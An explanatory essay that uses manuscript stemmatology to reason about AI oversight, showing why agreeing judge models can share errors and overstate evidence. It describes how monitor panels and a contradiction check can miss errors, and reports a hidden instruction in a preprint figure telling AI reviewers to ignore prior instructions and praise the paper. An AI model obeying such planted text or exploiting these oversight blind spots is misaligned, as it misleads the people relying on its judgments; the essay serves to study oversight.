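# Recovering truth from dependent and corrupted sources as a model for AI oversight

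## Why can many agreeing sources still be wrong?

Textual criticism is the attempt to recover what an author wrote when the author's own copy is lost, as it is for practically all Greek and Roman literature. Scribes copied a work by hand, later scribes copied those copies, and each added some mistakes to the ones already on the page. The surviving manuscripts differ in many places, and at each one the critic has to decide which version goes back to the author, with no way to look up the answer.

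People who supervise AI systems now face a similar problem. They ask several models the same question, or have several models grade one answer, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right, often when nobody has an answer key. How strongly agreement supports an answer depends on how the sources came to agree. Philologists, the scholars who study and edit old texts, spent more than a century working out how to judge this.

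### A lost original and its copies

Philologists call each surviving copy of a text a witness, a word they took from the courtroom, as Paolo Chiesa explains in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). A witness's wording at a given place in the text is its reading. The original is the text as the author left it.

One of Chiesa's examples is Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts from the ninth to the twelfth centuries. Near the end, a court of gods condemns Claudius to play dice with a box that has a hole in the bottom. Two manuscripts have him about to throw from the rattling box (*missurus erat resonante*). The oldest has *missurus fratrae sonante*, which makes no sense, so editors can easily reject it. The choice is harder when both readings are decent Latin and either could be Seneca's.

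Chiesa warns against choosing a reading by counting the manuscripts that contain it. Suppose manuscripts B, C and D share one reading and manuscript A has another. If B, C and D all descend from a single lost manuscript, they are evidence only of what that manuscript contained, so they count as one source against A. A manuscript copied from another that still exists adds no evidence. The critic therefore has to know which manuscripts were copied from which before counting. Philologists record these relations in a family tree called a stemma, which often reaches back only to the archetype, the latest lost copy from which all the surviving manuscripts descend.

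### Several models and no answer key

An overseer is a person or AI model that judges whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. An AI model in that role is called a judge model. Judge models are already used to grade benchmarks, filter the text on which new models train, supply reward signals for training and monitor systems in use (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). They are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than human graders.

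Checking a model's work depends on the checker still being informative when the model is wrong. If both make the same mistake, the check misses it. Gorbett and colleagues call this false agreement, where two overseers accept the same false claim. Measuring it normally requires correct labels, which are missing where oversight matters most.

Ordinary users face the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a person who in effect convenes a panel by consulting a second model and then a third, or by asking one model the same question repeatedly. This person sees only the verdicts, so they can't tell a panel that is unanimously wrong from one that is unanimously right.

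### Condorcet's theorem and the price of copying

The mathematical case for asking more sources goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the chance that a majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty if three conditions hold. First, the question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Second, every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. Third, the voters are independent, meaning that learning one of them got it wrong gives no information about whether the others did.

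If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any single judge. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote, the panel is no more accurate than one judge when two of them take their verdict from the same source. Those two always vote together and form a majority, so the third judge can never change the outcome. The panel is right only when the shared source is right, which is 80% of the time.

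| Three judges, each right 80% of the time | Majority is right | All three agree | All three agree and are wrong | Chance of being right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Two copy one source | 80% | 68% | 4% | 94.1% |
| All three copy one source | 80% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Copying makes this panel less accurate but makes its judges agree more often, so ranking panels by unanimity would put the independent panel last. The 94.1% in the middle row is also exactly the figure for two independent judges who agree, so the third vote adds no evidence.

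Accurate, independent advisers often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet in about 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. They suggest comparing a real panel with this independent baseline. If the panel disagrees less than expected, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, that is evidence that the advisers depend on one another.

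Judges who never copy or otherwise influence each other may still not be independent in Condorcet's sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume they are. A secret ballot stops one juror from swaying another, but the same lying witness can still mislead them both. Shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even heat or noise in the room, can push their judgments in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated".

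Suppose a panel of judges answers a set of questions, one in ten of which is misleading. Each judge is right seven times in eight on ordinary questions but only once in eight on misleading ones, and within each type the judges err independently. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three judges is right 86.6% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 89.8% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 90% but never exceeds it, because each added judge makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading questions. This fits the theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann offer in place of Condorcet's, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

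Real judge models are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) put the equivalent for ten judges at roughly 3.5 votes.

### Three reasons for agreement

Sources may agree because they are all right, because they all inherited one error, or because they each made the same error independently. Agreement alone does not show which of these happened.

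Agreement on the truth is weak evidence of where the sources came from. Chiesa points out that many scribes may have independently copied their source texts faithfully, so a correct reading in all their manuscripts doesn't prove that the manuscripts are connected. Similarly, two AI models can both multiply two numbers correctly even if they have nothing else in common.

An inherited error is a single mistake that appears in several sources. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error caused all three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the affected construction. Because all three depended on the same mistake,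 they were not independent support for one another.

Separate sources make the same error mostly when it is easy to make. Philologists call such coincidences polygenesis. In Chiesa's example, a scribe drops a name from a list of similar names, and a second scribe, working from a different manuscript, may well drop the same one. Shared errors are even easier with yes-or-no verdicts, because two judges who are wrong about the same item must give the same answer. Long written answers provide more evidence of whether sources are independent. If two models produce the same odd phrase, they probably got it from a common source.

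The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has both kinds of history. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to the digitisation of two papers from the 1950s, which joined "vegetative" in one column of print to "electron" in another. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently for an unrelated reason, which makes it a case of polygenesis. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

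Language models learned the phrase differently, most likely from Common Crawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages on which developers train models. When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. If Common Crawl was the source, anyone reassured by getting the phrase from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 would have relied on the same web scrape twice.

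The remedy depends on the kind of error. When sources inherit an error, one can look for their common source and count it once. This doesn't work when judges make the same error without a common source, and even a new judge with no ties to the panel may make it too.

### What corresponds to what

The comparison between manuscripts and AI models runs as follows.

| In textual criticism | In AI oversight |
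|---|---|
| Original: the text as its author left it | The correct answer, or the correct verdict on an output |
| Witness: a surviving copy | One model's output, or one overseer's verdict |
| Reading: what a witness has at a given place | What an output or verdict has on a given question |
| Copying from an earlier manuscript | Training on the same data or on another model's outputs; briefing with the same documents or instructions |
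| Shared error: the same departure from the original in several witnesses | The same wrong answer or verdict from several sources |

Copying is the loosest parallel between manuscripts and AI models. A scribe usually copied one manuscript, occasionally two or three, word by word. Training blends an immense number of texts, and most of what a model produces is not a copy of any of them. Briefing is closer to the scribe's case because, if two judge models work from the same faulty summary, a reader can trace their shared error to a specific passage in it.

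Even a corrupt manuscript of Seneca derives from something Seneca wrote, but an AI answer need not derive from anything true. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes how scientists posted findings online in 2024 about "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly affected the eyes after computer use. They had invented the disease, the authors and the funding, which they credited in part to the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Several popular chatbots later offered bixonimania as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A critic who traced those answers perfectly back to their source would recover the text of a hoax. A model can also work out a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training data, whereas a scribe with a corrupt page could restore the author's words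 only by guessing or finding another copy.

AI sources have a great advantage over manuscripts because an overseer can question them again. A textual critic has only the manuscripts that survive, but an overseer can rephrase a question, add another model to the panel, or ask about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both is certainly wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both claims, an overseer can tell that they share an error without needing an answer key.

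The check catches only errors that produce a contradiction. In an illustration from the same paper, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check catches the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, and nothing distinguishes those verdicts from confident, correct ones. If developers train a model to answer opposite claims consistently, it will rarely contradict itself, so the check will miss almost all its remaining errors.

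AI outputs can come to fit the rule used to judge them, either through training or because somebody shapes the material on purpose. Editors of ancient texts never had this difficulty, because medieval scribes couldn't write to suit rules that nineteenth-century editors would later use to choose between readings. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and review a preprint favourably. The research sleuth Nick Brown found it inside one of the preprint's figures, in tiny type of the same colour as the graph. Several judge models reading that file could all return the same praise because of the hidden instruction, so their agreement would not be evidence that the paper was good.

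## How did philologists rebuild a text from copied errors?

Scribes seldom recorded which manuscript they were copying, so an editor usually has to work out how the copies are related from the copies themselves. In the nineteenth century philologists learned to do this from the mistakes that manuscripts share. Their procedure, called the common-error method, has two stages. In the first, recension, the editor compares the witnesses, draws the stemma and recovers as much of the archetype as the stemma allows. Once that is done, the editor asks whether the author could have written the archetype's text and tries to correct it where the answer is no.

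Many scholars name the method after Karl Lachmann, a Berlin professor of Latin whose 1850 edition of Lucretius made it famous. Most (2019), in *Karl Lachmann (1793–1851)*, follows the historian Sebastiano Timpanaro in concluding that Lachmann neither invented it nor applied it consistently. The French medievalist Gaston Paris has a better claim. Paolo Trovato, in Roelli's handbook, dates the method to Paris's 1872 edition of the Old French life of Saint Alexis, the first to sort manuscripts into families systematically by shared errors alone. The German classicist Paul Maas supplied the theory. Maas (1927), in *Textkritik*, set out the whole procedure in a few dense pages of numbered rules, and Maas (1937), in *Leitfehler und stemmatische Typen*, added the analysis of errors that later accounts rely on. Ziffer (2021), in *Stemmatologisches*, published the single page on which Maas had drafted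 the 1937 work's central definitions in October 1935.

### Why only shared errors prove kinship

Suppose a scribe miscopies a given word with probability e, writing one of k equally likely wrong forms. Two scribes working independently from correct copies both miscopy the word with probability e². When they do, they write the same wrong form one time in k, so they share an error with probability e²/k. If one scribe instead copies the other's manuscript exactly, the two manuscripts share an error whenever the earlier scribe made one, which has probability e.

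With an error rate of 2% and five possible wrong forms, the figures are these.

| At one place, both manuscripts have | Independent scribes | One an exact copy of the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same error | e²/k = 0.00008 | e = 0.02 | k/e = 250 |
| The correct reading | (1 − e)² = 0.9604 | 1 − e = 0.98 | 1/(1 − e) ≈ 1.02 |

A shared error is 250 times as likely if one manuscript is a copy of the other than if the two are independent. A shared correct reading is only about 1.02 times as likely, so it is almost no evidence of copying. An editor might start out thinking that copying is 100 times less likely than independence. After finding one shared error, the editor would think copying 2.5 times as likely as independence, and a second shared error elsewhere in the text would raise the odds to 625 to one.

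Real copyists make mistakes too, and allowing for them sharpens the contrast between shared errors and shared correct readings. Suppose the copyist also has a 2% error rate. Both manuscripts then have the correct reading with probability 0.98 × 0.98, the same as for independent scribes, so a shared correct reading is no evidence of copying. The ratio for a shared error falls only from 250 to 245.

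"Error" here means a departure from what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. Aidan Conti, in Roelli's handbook, gives an example from the *Legenda aurea*, a medieval collection of saints' lives, which dates the Muslim invasion of Sicily to 331, five centuries too early. The mistake came from the compiler's own source, so it belongs to the original text. Manuscripts with 331 preserve the original reading, so their agreement doesn't show that they are closely related. Scribes who changed the date to 831 corrected the history but introduced an error in the philologist's sense. Even that shared error is poor evidence that manuscripts are closely related, because anyone who knew the history could have made the same correction.

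The method is to some extent circular, as Roelli concedes. The editor needs the stemma to work out what the author wrote, but has to know what the author wrote to recognise the errors used to build the stemma. Roelli compares the process to a spiral, since each pass through the text improves the editor's understanding of it. In practice, editors start where they can be confident that the text is wrong, such as where a sentence is nonsense or part of the story is missing. They build the stemma from those errors, then use it to choose between readings that both make sense. The contradictory verdicts that Gorbett and colleagues collect from judge models could serve as a similar starting point.

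### Hard to make twice, hard to correct

The ratio for a shared error is k/e, so it is large when the error is rare (low e) and could easily have taken another form (high k). If half of all scribes would miscopy a certain word, all in the same way, then e is 0.5, k is 1, and the ratio is only 2. Philologists call such coincidences polygenesis, a term they took from Giorgio Pasquali, an Italian classicist whose 1934 book grew out of a review of Maas. A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so k is also 1, and even at an error rate of 2% a shared wrong verdict has a ratio of only 50.

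Maas called the errors that do show how manuscripts are related *Leitfehler*, "guiding errors". According to the lexicon entry *Leitfehler*, he had in mind the *Leitfossil*, or index fossil, which geologists use to identify a layer of rock. In English they are usually called indicative errors, and philologists use them in two ways.

A conjunctive error is shared by two or more witnesses and is so unlikely to have happened twice that they must have got it from a common source, or one from another. Conti takes an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has *omnia existentia*, "all existing things", which the argument requires, while two others have *divina existentia*, "divine existing things". *Omnia* and *divina* don't look much alike, so two scribes are unlikely to have confused them independently.

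A separative error is an error in manuscript A that manuscript B lacks and that the scribe of B could not have removed by guessing. It shows that B does not descend from A. The strength of this inference depends on how good scribes were at guessing. If a scribe copying from A would have corrected the error nine times in ten, we would expect B to lack it even if B descends from A. If a scribe would have corrected it only one time in a hundred, its absence from B is evidence of about a hundred to one against descent.

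Some errors serve one of these purposes but not the other. Conti also discusses a homily on the betrayal of Christ in which Judas comes to the priests, tells them to follow him (*et dixit eis*, "and said to them"), and then gives them a signal (*et dedit eis signum*, "and gave them a signal"). A Salzburg manuscript omits the speech, apparently because the scribe's eye jumped from *et dixit eis* to *et dedit eis*. The omission is a poor conjunctive error because a second scribe might easily make the same jump. It is still an excellent separative error, since nobody who had only the shorter text could have supplied the speech.

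Editors prefer to group manuscripts by shared errors that are hard both to make and to correct. Chiesa explains that if an error is easy to correct, some scribes in the family will have corrected it, and an editor who defines the family by that error will leave out their manuscripts.

*Error, indicative or significant*, a lexicon entry, treats an error's significance as a matter of degree. Some scholars have tried to assign numerical weights to different kinds of variant, but they lack good data. Maas complained in 1927 that collections of scribal errors illustrated mistakes everyone already accepted as possible, without showing how often each kind occurred or which kinds never did. He proposed that scholars take manuscripts whose source survives, list every change the scribe made, and sort the changes by type, period and region. Nearly a century later, Conti reports that few people have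 studied such pairs of source and copy in depth. Not many pairs exist, and editors usually exclude the copy as useless for reconstructing the text. Editors therefore still rely largely on experience to estimate the probabilities on which the method depends.

### Derived copies

If two witnesses, A and B, are related, either B descends from A, A descends from B, or both descend from some lost manuscript. Maas's test, as Trovato sets it out, is to compare their indicative errors.

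| Indicative errors | Relation |
|---|---|
| B has all of A's and at least one more | B may descend from A |
| A has all of B's and at least one more | A may descend from B |
| They share some, and each has at least one that the other lacks | Both descend from a lost manuscript |

If manuscript B descends from manuscript A, it inherits A's errors and adds its own, and any correct reading in B was either in A already or is somebody's guess. Editors call B a *codex descriptus*, or derived copy, and discard it. Maas applied the same rule to a manuscript whose source is lost, if the editor can reconstruct that source without it. Discarding a derived copy loses nothing unless its source was damaged after the copy was made, in which case the copy may be the only record of the lost words.

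The table has "may" in two rows because a list of errors can't quite prove descent. If A and B are both copies of one lost manuscript and A's scribe made no new mistakes, B will have all of A's errors and some more, exactly as if it had been copied from A. Maas saw this problem and recommended looking for physical evidence. If a hole in one manuscript has destroyed some letters, and the same letters are missing from an undamaged manuscript, the undamaged one descends from the damaged one. The same follows if a scribe copying prose has left out words that don't form a unit of sense but fill exactly one line in the supposed source.

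Lachmann's work on Lucretius provides a famous and very strong example of an indicative error. His preface, translated in Most's *Translation of the Introduction of Caroli Lachmanni in T. Lucretii Cari* (2019), argues that the archetype had 26 lines to a page and therefore 52 to a leaf. In a manuscript called the Quadratus and some related fragments, several passages are missing from their proper places and appear together at the end of the poem. Two of those passages are each exactly 52 lines long. Lachmann concluded that leaves had come loose from the archetype and that somebody had put them back at the end. In another surviving manuscript, the Oblongus, the passages are in their proper places. He inferred that its scribe had copied the archetype before the leaves came loose, since a later scribe would not have known where they belonged.

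Another of Lachmann's arguments is less secure. He held that the Italian manuscripts of Lucretius, though very close to the Oblongus, did not descend from it, because they sometimes agree with the Quadratus in readings "which no one could have produced by conjecture". This separative-error argument depends on Lachmann's estimate of what a clever Renaissance scholar could guess. Maas warned editors that if other evidence marks a manuscript as a derived copy, a correct reading that its scribe could have guessed is no reason to keep the manuscript.

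Editors before Lachmann often followed the majority of manuscripts, the oldest one, or the one they thought best. Maas rejected majorities because a hundred manuscripts descended from one carry less weight than that one. Age is not much better as a guide. Fewer rounds of copying probably separate an older manuscript from the original, but Chiesa notes that this is a statistical tendency. A late manuscript may be a direct copy of the archetype when much older ones are not.

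### Seneca's three manuscripts

Seneca's satire on Claudius, the *Apocolocyntosis*, is short and has only three main manuscripts, so a reader can follow the method from beginning to end. Chiesa labels them S (from St Gallen, the oldest), V (from Valenciennes) and L (from London, the latest).

The editor first checks whether any of the three witnesses derives from another. S is the oldest, so it can't have come from V or L. S alone garbles the line about the rattling dice box, with *fratrae sonante* for *erat resonante*, and Chiesa takes this as a sign that V and L did not come from S. The garbled line is weaker evidence than it looks, because without word spaces the two versions differ only in an *f* for an *e* and an *ae* for an *e*, and a scribe who knew Latin well might have corrected it. But S has other errors of its own, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this line. V also has errors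 that L lacks, so L does not derive from V, and L is too late to be V's source. The editor therefore keeps all three witnesses.

Next, the editor looks for errors that some of the witnesses share. In chapter 10 the emperor Augustus, appalled at the murders Claudius ordered, asks what he can say about so many men of such quality, *de tot ac talibus viris*. S has the correct text, but V and L both replace *ac talibus* with *actibus*, "acts", which makes no sense in the sentence. The slip is easy to make, since *ac talibus* written without a space becomes *actibus* when two letters drop out, but it is much less likely that two scribes made it independently. Chiesa concludes that the error was already in a lost manuscript from which V and L both descend. He calls it α (alpha), following the custom of naming lost manuscripts with Greek letters.

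One dropped syllable is weak evidence for grouping manuscripts into a family, and Maas required editors to support each link in a stemma with several characteristic errors. V and L share another error in chapter 9, where the god Janus complains that becoming a god used to be a great thing, but *iam Fabam mimum fecisti*, "now you have made it a *Faba mimum*". This was a stage show of the lowest kind, and Romans used its name for anything worthless. V and L both have *nimium*, "too much", instead of *mimum*.

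Chiesa rejects *nimium* as evidence because two scribes could easily have misread the rare word *mimum* as the common word *nimium* independently. In many medieval hands, scribes wrote *i*, *n*, *m* and *u* as rows of identical short strokes, and both words have twelve strokes, which makes the error even easier. The error fits the family that *actibus* suggests, but it could not have established that family.

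The word before it should be *Fabam*, but all three manuscripts have *famam* or *fama*, "fame". Chiesa infers that all three descend from a single lost manuscript, the archetype, which already had this error. He calls the archetype ω (omega).

A sceptic could object that *famam* is the same kind of error as *nimium*, with a puzzled scribe replacing an obscure word with a familiar one. If two scribes could do that independently at *mimum*, perhaps three could at *Fabam*. Pasquali warned that even an error found in every manuscript of a work may have arisen separately in each. A gap in the same satire is better evidence for a faulty archetype. Between chapters 7 and 8 the story breaks off and resumes somewhere else, and a large piece of text seems to be missing from every manuscript. Three scribes might independently misread the same strange word, but they are very unlikely to have independently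 lost the same long passage.

The stemma that results is small.

```
        O      what Seneca wrote (lost)
        |
        ω      archetype (lost): "fama(m)" for "Fabam"
       / \
      S   α    lost: "actibus" for "ac talibus"
         / \
        V   L
```

Chiesa reports that the current critical editions show the same relations between these three manuscripts. About forty later copies also survive, but their scribes rewrote the text freely and often combined several sources. The editors don't try to place them all.

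### From the stemma to the text

Once an editor has the stemma, most choices between readings become mechanical. At any place in the text, the three manuscripts can agree or disagree in only five ways. In the table, x, y and z stand for different readings.

| S | V | L | What the editor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x | The archetype had x |
| x | x | y | α had x, and so did the archetype; y is a slip in L |
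| x | y | x | α had x, and so did the archetype; y is a slip in V |
| x | y | y | α had y; the archetype had x or y, and the stemma can't show which |
| x | y | z | The reading of α is uncertain, and so is the archetype's |

The second and third rows rest on the same probability argument. Suppose S and V agree against L. If the archetype α had L's reading, the scribes behind S and V must have arrived at their shared reading separately. It is far more likely that α had the reading in S and V and that a single error entered the text between α and L. The inference fails when the error is easy to make, because the scribes behind S and V might then have made it independently.

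In the fourth row V and L agree against S, so a majority vote would choose their reading, y. Suppose that V, L and S were three independent copies of the archetype, with the same error rate and number of wrong forms as before, and that x and y are equally plausible. If the archetype had y, only the scribe of S made a mistake. If it had x, the scribes of V and L independently made the same mistake. The first case is 245 times as probable, so the majority would almost certainly be right.

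But V and L both descend from α. If the archetype had y, a scribe made an error between the archetype and S. If it had x, a scribe made an error between the archetype and α, and V and L copied it. Each history needs one error and the two are equally probable, so the odds fall from 245:1 to 1:1. V and L together count as one vote against S, and a hundred more copies of α would not change the odds.

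Having both V and L is still useful. Where one has a slip, the other usually shows what α had, so the editor knows α's reading more securely than from either alone. But because both are copies of α, together they count as only one piece of evidence for the original reading.

An editor of the satire who ignored this and followed the majority would put the nonsensical *actibus* into Augustus's speech, because two of the three manuscripts have it. Following the oldest manuscript instead would put *fratrae sonante* into the line about the dice box. S is right in one of these places and α in the other, so an editor can't rely on either branch throughout. Maas made it a rule for two-branched stemmas that the editor must examine every disagreement separately, however unequal the branches are in quality, because a branch that alone preserved the true reading in one place may have done so in others.

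### Closed and open recension

Pasquali introduced a distinction between closed and open recension. Recension is closed when the editor can establish the archetype's reading mechanically from the pattern of agreement among the witnesses. It is open when that pattern supports two or more readings equally, so the editor must use judgement to choose between them.

Suppose somebody found a fourth manuscript of the *Apocolocyntosis*, K, which descended from the archetype independently of both S and α. Wherever V and L disagreed with S, the editor could check K. If K agreed with V and L, the archetype almost certainly had their reading, because agreement between α and K would give the odds of 245 to one that agreement between V and L alone could not. If K agreed with S, the same reasoning would favour S. The editor would need to use judgement only where all three branches differed, or where two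 of them might have made the same easy mistake. A stemma with three branches therefore gives a mostly closed recension, whereas with two branches the editor has to decide every time they disagree.

The number of branches in a stemma therefore greatly affects how much the method can settle. The French medievalist Joseph Bédier attacked the method in 1928 because the stemmas editors drew nearly always had exactly two branches. Recension can also be open because scribes combined readings from several manuscripts, so shared errors no longer follow a single tree. Maas's rules assume that every scribe copied from only one source.

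Lachmann hoped to take personal taste out of editing, but he could not settle the text of Lucretius by comparing manuscripts alone. Where the Oblongus and Quadratus manuscripts disagreed and no other witness showed which was mistaken, he wrote that "one has to use judgment in editing". He added that in such cases it is easier to argue which reading is true than to establish which is older. An editor then weighs the author's style and the sense of the passage, and asks which reading a scribe would more naturally have turned into the other. Maas held that if one reading makes sense only as a corruption of the other, the other was in the archetype.

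This makes editing more objective, though less so than nineteenth-century scholars hoped. In the *Apocolocyntosis*, the stemma lets an editor reject nearly every reading found only in V or only in L, so the editor needs to use judgement only where S and α disagree.

### Beyond the archetype

Recension can't go back further than the archetype, because comparing the surviving witnesses can't reveal an error that all of them inherited. *Famam* is one such error. All three manuscripts have the word or something close to it, so the rules in the table unambiguously assign it to the archetype.

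An archetype need not be a good or early text. It holds its position because other lines of copying happened to die out. Roelli gives the example of Varro's treatise on the Latin language, whose surviving archetype is a very corrupt eleventh-century manuscript, written more than a thousand years after Varro. Maas wrote that he knew of no long classical work whose archetype had few enough errors to be the author's original.

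To get past the archetype, the editor has to reason from something other than the witnesses. Maas divided this work into examining the transmitted text and then, if necessary, conjecturing a better one. The editor may find the transmitted wording the best imaginable, as good as some alternative, worse but bearable, or unbearable. The editor keeps the best, replaces the unbearable, and remains in some doubt about everything between. Correcting the archetype by conjecture is called emendation. For example, editors who print *Fabam* where every manuscript has *famam* or *fama* can make this correction because they know a Roman expression that the scribes did not.

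Emendations typically remove something odd, but authors write odd things on purpose. Maas held that writers depart from normal usage only to say something it can't express. An oddity in Seneca is therefore probably a scribe's if Seneca could have said exactly the same thing in the normal way, but may well be his own if he couldn't. When several emendations are available, the editor should prefer the one that best suits the author's style and subject, and only after that the one that most easily explains how the error arose. Maas thought editors relied too much on explanations of the error, since a scribe can make almost any mistake. He argued that the need for a particular reading can outweigh any difficulty in explaining how it was miscopied.

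This kind of reasoning can be tested when somebody discovers a witness that branched off before the archetype, usually an ancient papyrus. By 1927 papyri had confirmed many brilliant conjectures, but nearly every find had also brought a surprise, and leading editions of the same texts disagreed widely. Maas took these facts together as a sign that editors' overall record was not very reliable. Even the ablest editors of the most widely read classics had overlooked corruption, doubted sound passages, accepted false conjectures as certain and rejected correct ones. Maas suspected that part of the trouble was a reluctance to admit failure.

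When editors believe a passage is corrupt and can't repair it, they print a small dagger (†), called an obelus or *crux*, beside it. Chiesa treats the gap between chapters 7 and 8 of the *Apocolocyntosis* as a case for the crux, since a reader can guess roughly what happened in the missing part but nobody can restore Seneca's words. Maas noted that even slight damage is often incurable if the author had written something rare or unexpected, because the editor then has no norm to work back to. Scribes are also most likely to corrupt such passages.

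Maas thought it much worse to leave a corruption unmarked than to question a sound passage by mistake. A mistaken conjecture provokes somebody to refute it, which helps everyone understand the passage better, but readers go on taking an unmarked corruption for the author's own words because nothing prompts them to question it.

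## How reliable were the family trees?

Editors try to avoid the circularity of the common-error method by starting from readings that are obviously wrong. A few can be enough, because each error that manuscripts share is strong evidence that they are related.

This fails if the editor misjudges which readings are the errors. Gaston Paris's 1872 edition of the life of Saint Alexis used four manuscripts, L, A, P and S. L and A often agree on one reading where P and S agree on another. Giovanni Palumbo explains in Roelli's handbook that this division fits three different family trees.

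| Pairs that share errors | Branches below the original |
|---|---|
| Only P and S | Three: L, A, and the family PS |
| Only L and A | Three: P, S, and the family LA |
| Both pairs, at different places | Two: LA and PS |

Suppose P and S share errors, while L and A agree only because both kept the original wording. If the editor mistakes a few of those original readings for errors, he or she will group L and A as a family and draw a stemma with two branches instead of three.

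Such mistakes are most likely near the top of the stemma, where obvious errors are scarce. An error that seems to mark one family may have stood in the archetype, with scribes in the other families correcting it. Or both readings may be the author's, if the author revised the work. Jacques Froger, a Benedictine monk who wrote about automating textual criticism, warned in 1968 that editors who relied only on indisputable errors would build stemmata on a "ridiculously small" number of them.

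### Bédier's forest

Joseph Bédier came to doubt the method through a poem he had edited. The *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short Old French work by Jean Renart, survives in seven manuscripts. In 1890 Bédier used shared errors to sort them into two families, and his former teacher, Paris, replied that there were three. Bédier returned to the poem in 1913 and again in 1928. By then he had collected 110 stemmata from editions of French texts, and 105 of them had exactly two branches at the top. He wrote that one such tree was nothing strange, but that so many together made a *silva portentosa*, a monstrous forest.

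Bédier suspected that editors first sorted manuscripts into three or more families and then reduced the families to two, because they unconsciously wanted the freedom of choice that a two-branched stemma gives.

Bédier proposed that editors give up reconstruction, choose one good manuscript and print it with only its most glaring errors corrected. If a work survives in several versions, each should have its own edition. He had worked with musicologists on medieval songs, and they published the different melodies for a poem separately instead of trying to recover the original. He argued that a text assembled from several manuscripts under a doubtful stemma may be one that nobody in the Middle Ages read, whereas a scribe had at least made the single manuscript for real readers.

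Many editors of medieval French followed him. Paolo Trovato, also in Roelli's handbook, notes that they often worked on texts whose errors were hard to trace, and that the new procedure was much quicker. Classicists mostly kept the older method because their texts often contained some errors that were easy to identify.

Bédier's remedy depends on choosing a good manuscript, but editors have called manuscripts "good" because they were old, complete, easy to read or easy to get hold of. Finding the one closest to the original requires studying all the others, which is the work the remedy was supposed to avoid. Bédier himself didn't give up stemmata altogether. He accepted another scholar's two-branched stemma of the *Song of Roland* as true and based his edition on it. The Italian philologist Gianfranco Contini objected that an edition is a working hypothesis, so an editor who is unsure of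 the stemma should state the doubts and still look for the most probable text.

### The manuscripts that disappeared

Another reply to Bédier is that two-branched stemmata may be common because most manuscripts are lost. In 1946 Jean Fourquet distinguished the stemma from the real tree, which includes every copy that ever existed. If scribes made three copies of an original, and one of those copies was later lost along with all its descendants, a correct stemma of the surviving manuscripts would have two branches.

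Vincenzo Guidi and Trovato tested this on a tree they knew, that of the printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*. They treated it as a real tree and removed more and more of the editions. Trovato reports that for trees of this kind, with three branches and about thirty witnesses, losing 10 to 30% of the witnesses changed little. Losing 70 to 90% gave at least a 60% chance that only two branches would be left, and often both came from a single branch of the full tree. Some scholars objected that printed books spread differently from manuscripts.

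In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated the copying of manuscripts as well as their loss. At each three-month step, every manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of perishing. Copying stopped after 250 years, and losses continued for another 250. They simulated 10,000 traditions for each pair of rates and looked for the rates that best matched what survives of the French tales of Charlemagne, Arthur and other heroes. At those rates, about 99% of manuscripts disappeared, and 60 to 64% of the surviving stemmata had two branches. Among 117 real stemmata, 77% had two branches, with an uncertainty range of 65 to 86%.

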